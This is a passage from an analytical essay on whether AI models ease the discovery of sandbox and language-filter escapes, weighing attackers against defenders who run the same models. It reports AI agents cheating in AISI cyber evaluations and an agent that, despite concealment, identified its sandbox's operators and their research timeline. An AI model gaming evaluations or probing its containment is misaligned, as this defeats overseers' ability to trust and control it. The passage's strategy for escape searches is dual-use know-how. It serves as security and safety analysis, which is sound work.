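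Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no way to escape and no reason to look for one. The search is better evidence that serious incidents were rare in Anthropic's own testing than that models decline opportunities to escape.

### The argument from cheap attempts

The general argument that models should find language-level escapes more readily than people has five premises:

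1. Public escapes are numerous and well documented.
2. Models have learned from them.
3. Attempts are cheap and can run in parallel.
4. A program can check whether an attempt worked.
5. The model already runs code inside the sandbox.

If all five hold, an attacker can have a model recombine known tricks against a sandbox until a program reports success. All five are roughly true, but weaker than they sound.

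Documentation of old escapes helps maintainers as much as attackers, and most published holes have a fix. Attackers can still use a published escape against systems that haven't been updated. An old escape is also a good clue to where to find new ones, because fixes are often incomplete, as vm2 and Python's string formatting have shown.

A model that has memorised many escapes may still be poor at finding one that nobody has described. The best reason to suspect this is Astra's much lower score on V8 bugs newer than its training data. But according to The Decoder, the Institute thinks models are getting better at attacks largely because of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, they would keep improving at attacks even if nobody published another escape.

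Automated testing tools have for years run millions of random inputs against JavaScript engines, in parallel and at far less cost per attempt than a model. These tools are good at finding crashes but poor at detecting that a harmless-looking function gives access to something its author forgot, because nothing crashes when a script uses it. This sort of flaw has defeated most language filters, and a model that can read the filter's code has a real advantage over random inputs in finding it.

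Automatic checks can be fooled. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes are misleading. This matters a great deal to researchers but hardly at all to attackers, who will accept any way out. A more practical problem for attackers is that a reliable check requires a copy of the target. A hosted product may hide its filter and return only a vague error message, but vm2, smolagents, RestrictedPython and n8n can all be downloaded.

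Being inside the sandbox gives a model no advantage over a human attacker who can also put code there, by typing a request or planting a document. It also helps less if the model can't see its surroundings, but an experiment by AISI suggests that an agent can learn a lot about them. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide the surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that writes one short script and sees only the output would learn much less.

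Most of these objections narrow the gap between a model and a skilled person more than the gap between an attacker with a good model and the same attacker without one. A product's developer has to worry about the second gap.

### Defenders with the same models

Developers can run the same searches before an attacker does. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find flaws in Firefox, whose JavaScript engine is exposed to hostile code on every web page. Pogorelec reports that Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". That is encouraging for defenders, but Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of vulnerability discovery, so a program that has passed one model's search may not pass the next one's.

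The dependence between attempts helps defenders. If a thousand runs of one model tend to find the same holes, a developer who runs that model first will probably find most of what an attacker using it would find later. Wasmtime's developers did this in April, although they missed at least one serious flaw.

Defenders also have better tools for now. Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.2 blocks requests to write exploits, while approved users can use Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions. Business customers without approval can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code and tracks whether they have fixed what it finds. Models that anyone can download have no such filters, but they lag behind. In 2026 AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was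 six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results don't predict how soon downloadable models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's.

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if someone runs the search, writes a repair that works, publishes it and gets every user to install it. Attacks on Debian's version of Redis began three weeks after the fix. A large project such as Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, but vm2 is built into other people's applications, many of which kept the abandoned version for years.

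A better search for escapes also helps the maintainers of a language filter less than it helps those of an interpreter with memory-safety bugs. It would find the routes that earlier repairs left open, but the filter's maintainers would still have to close them one at a time while the language and runtime keep changing.
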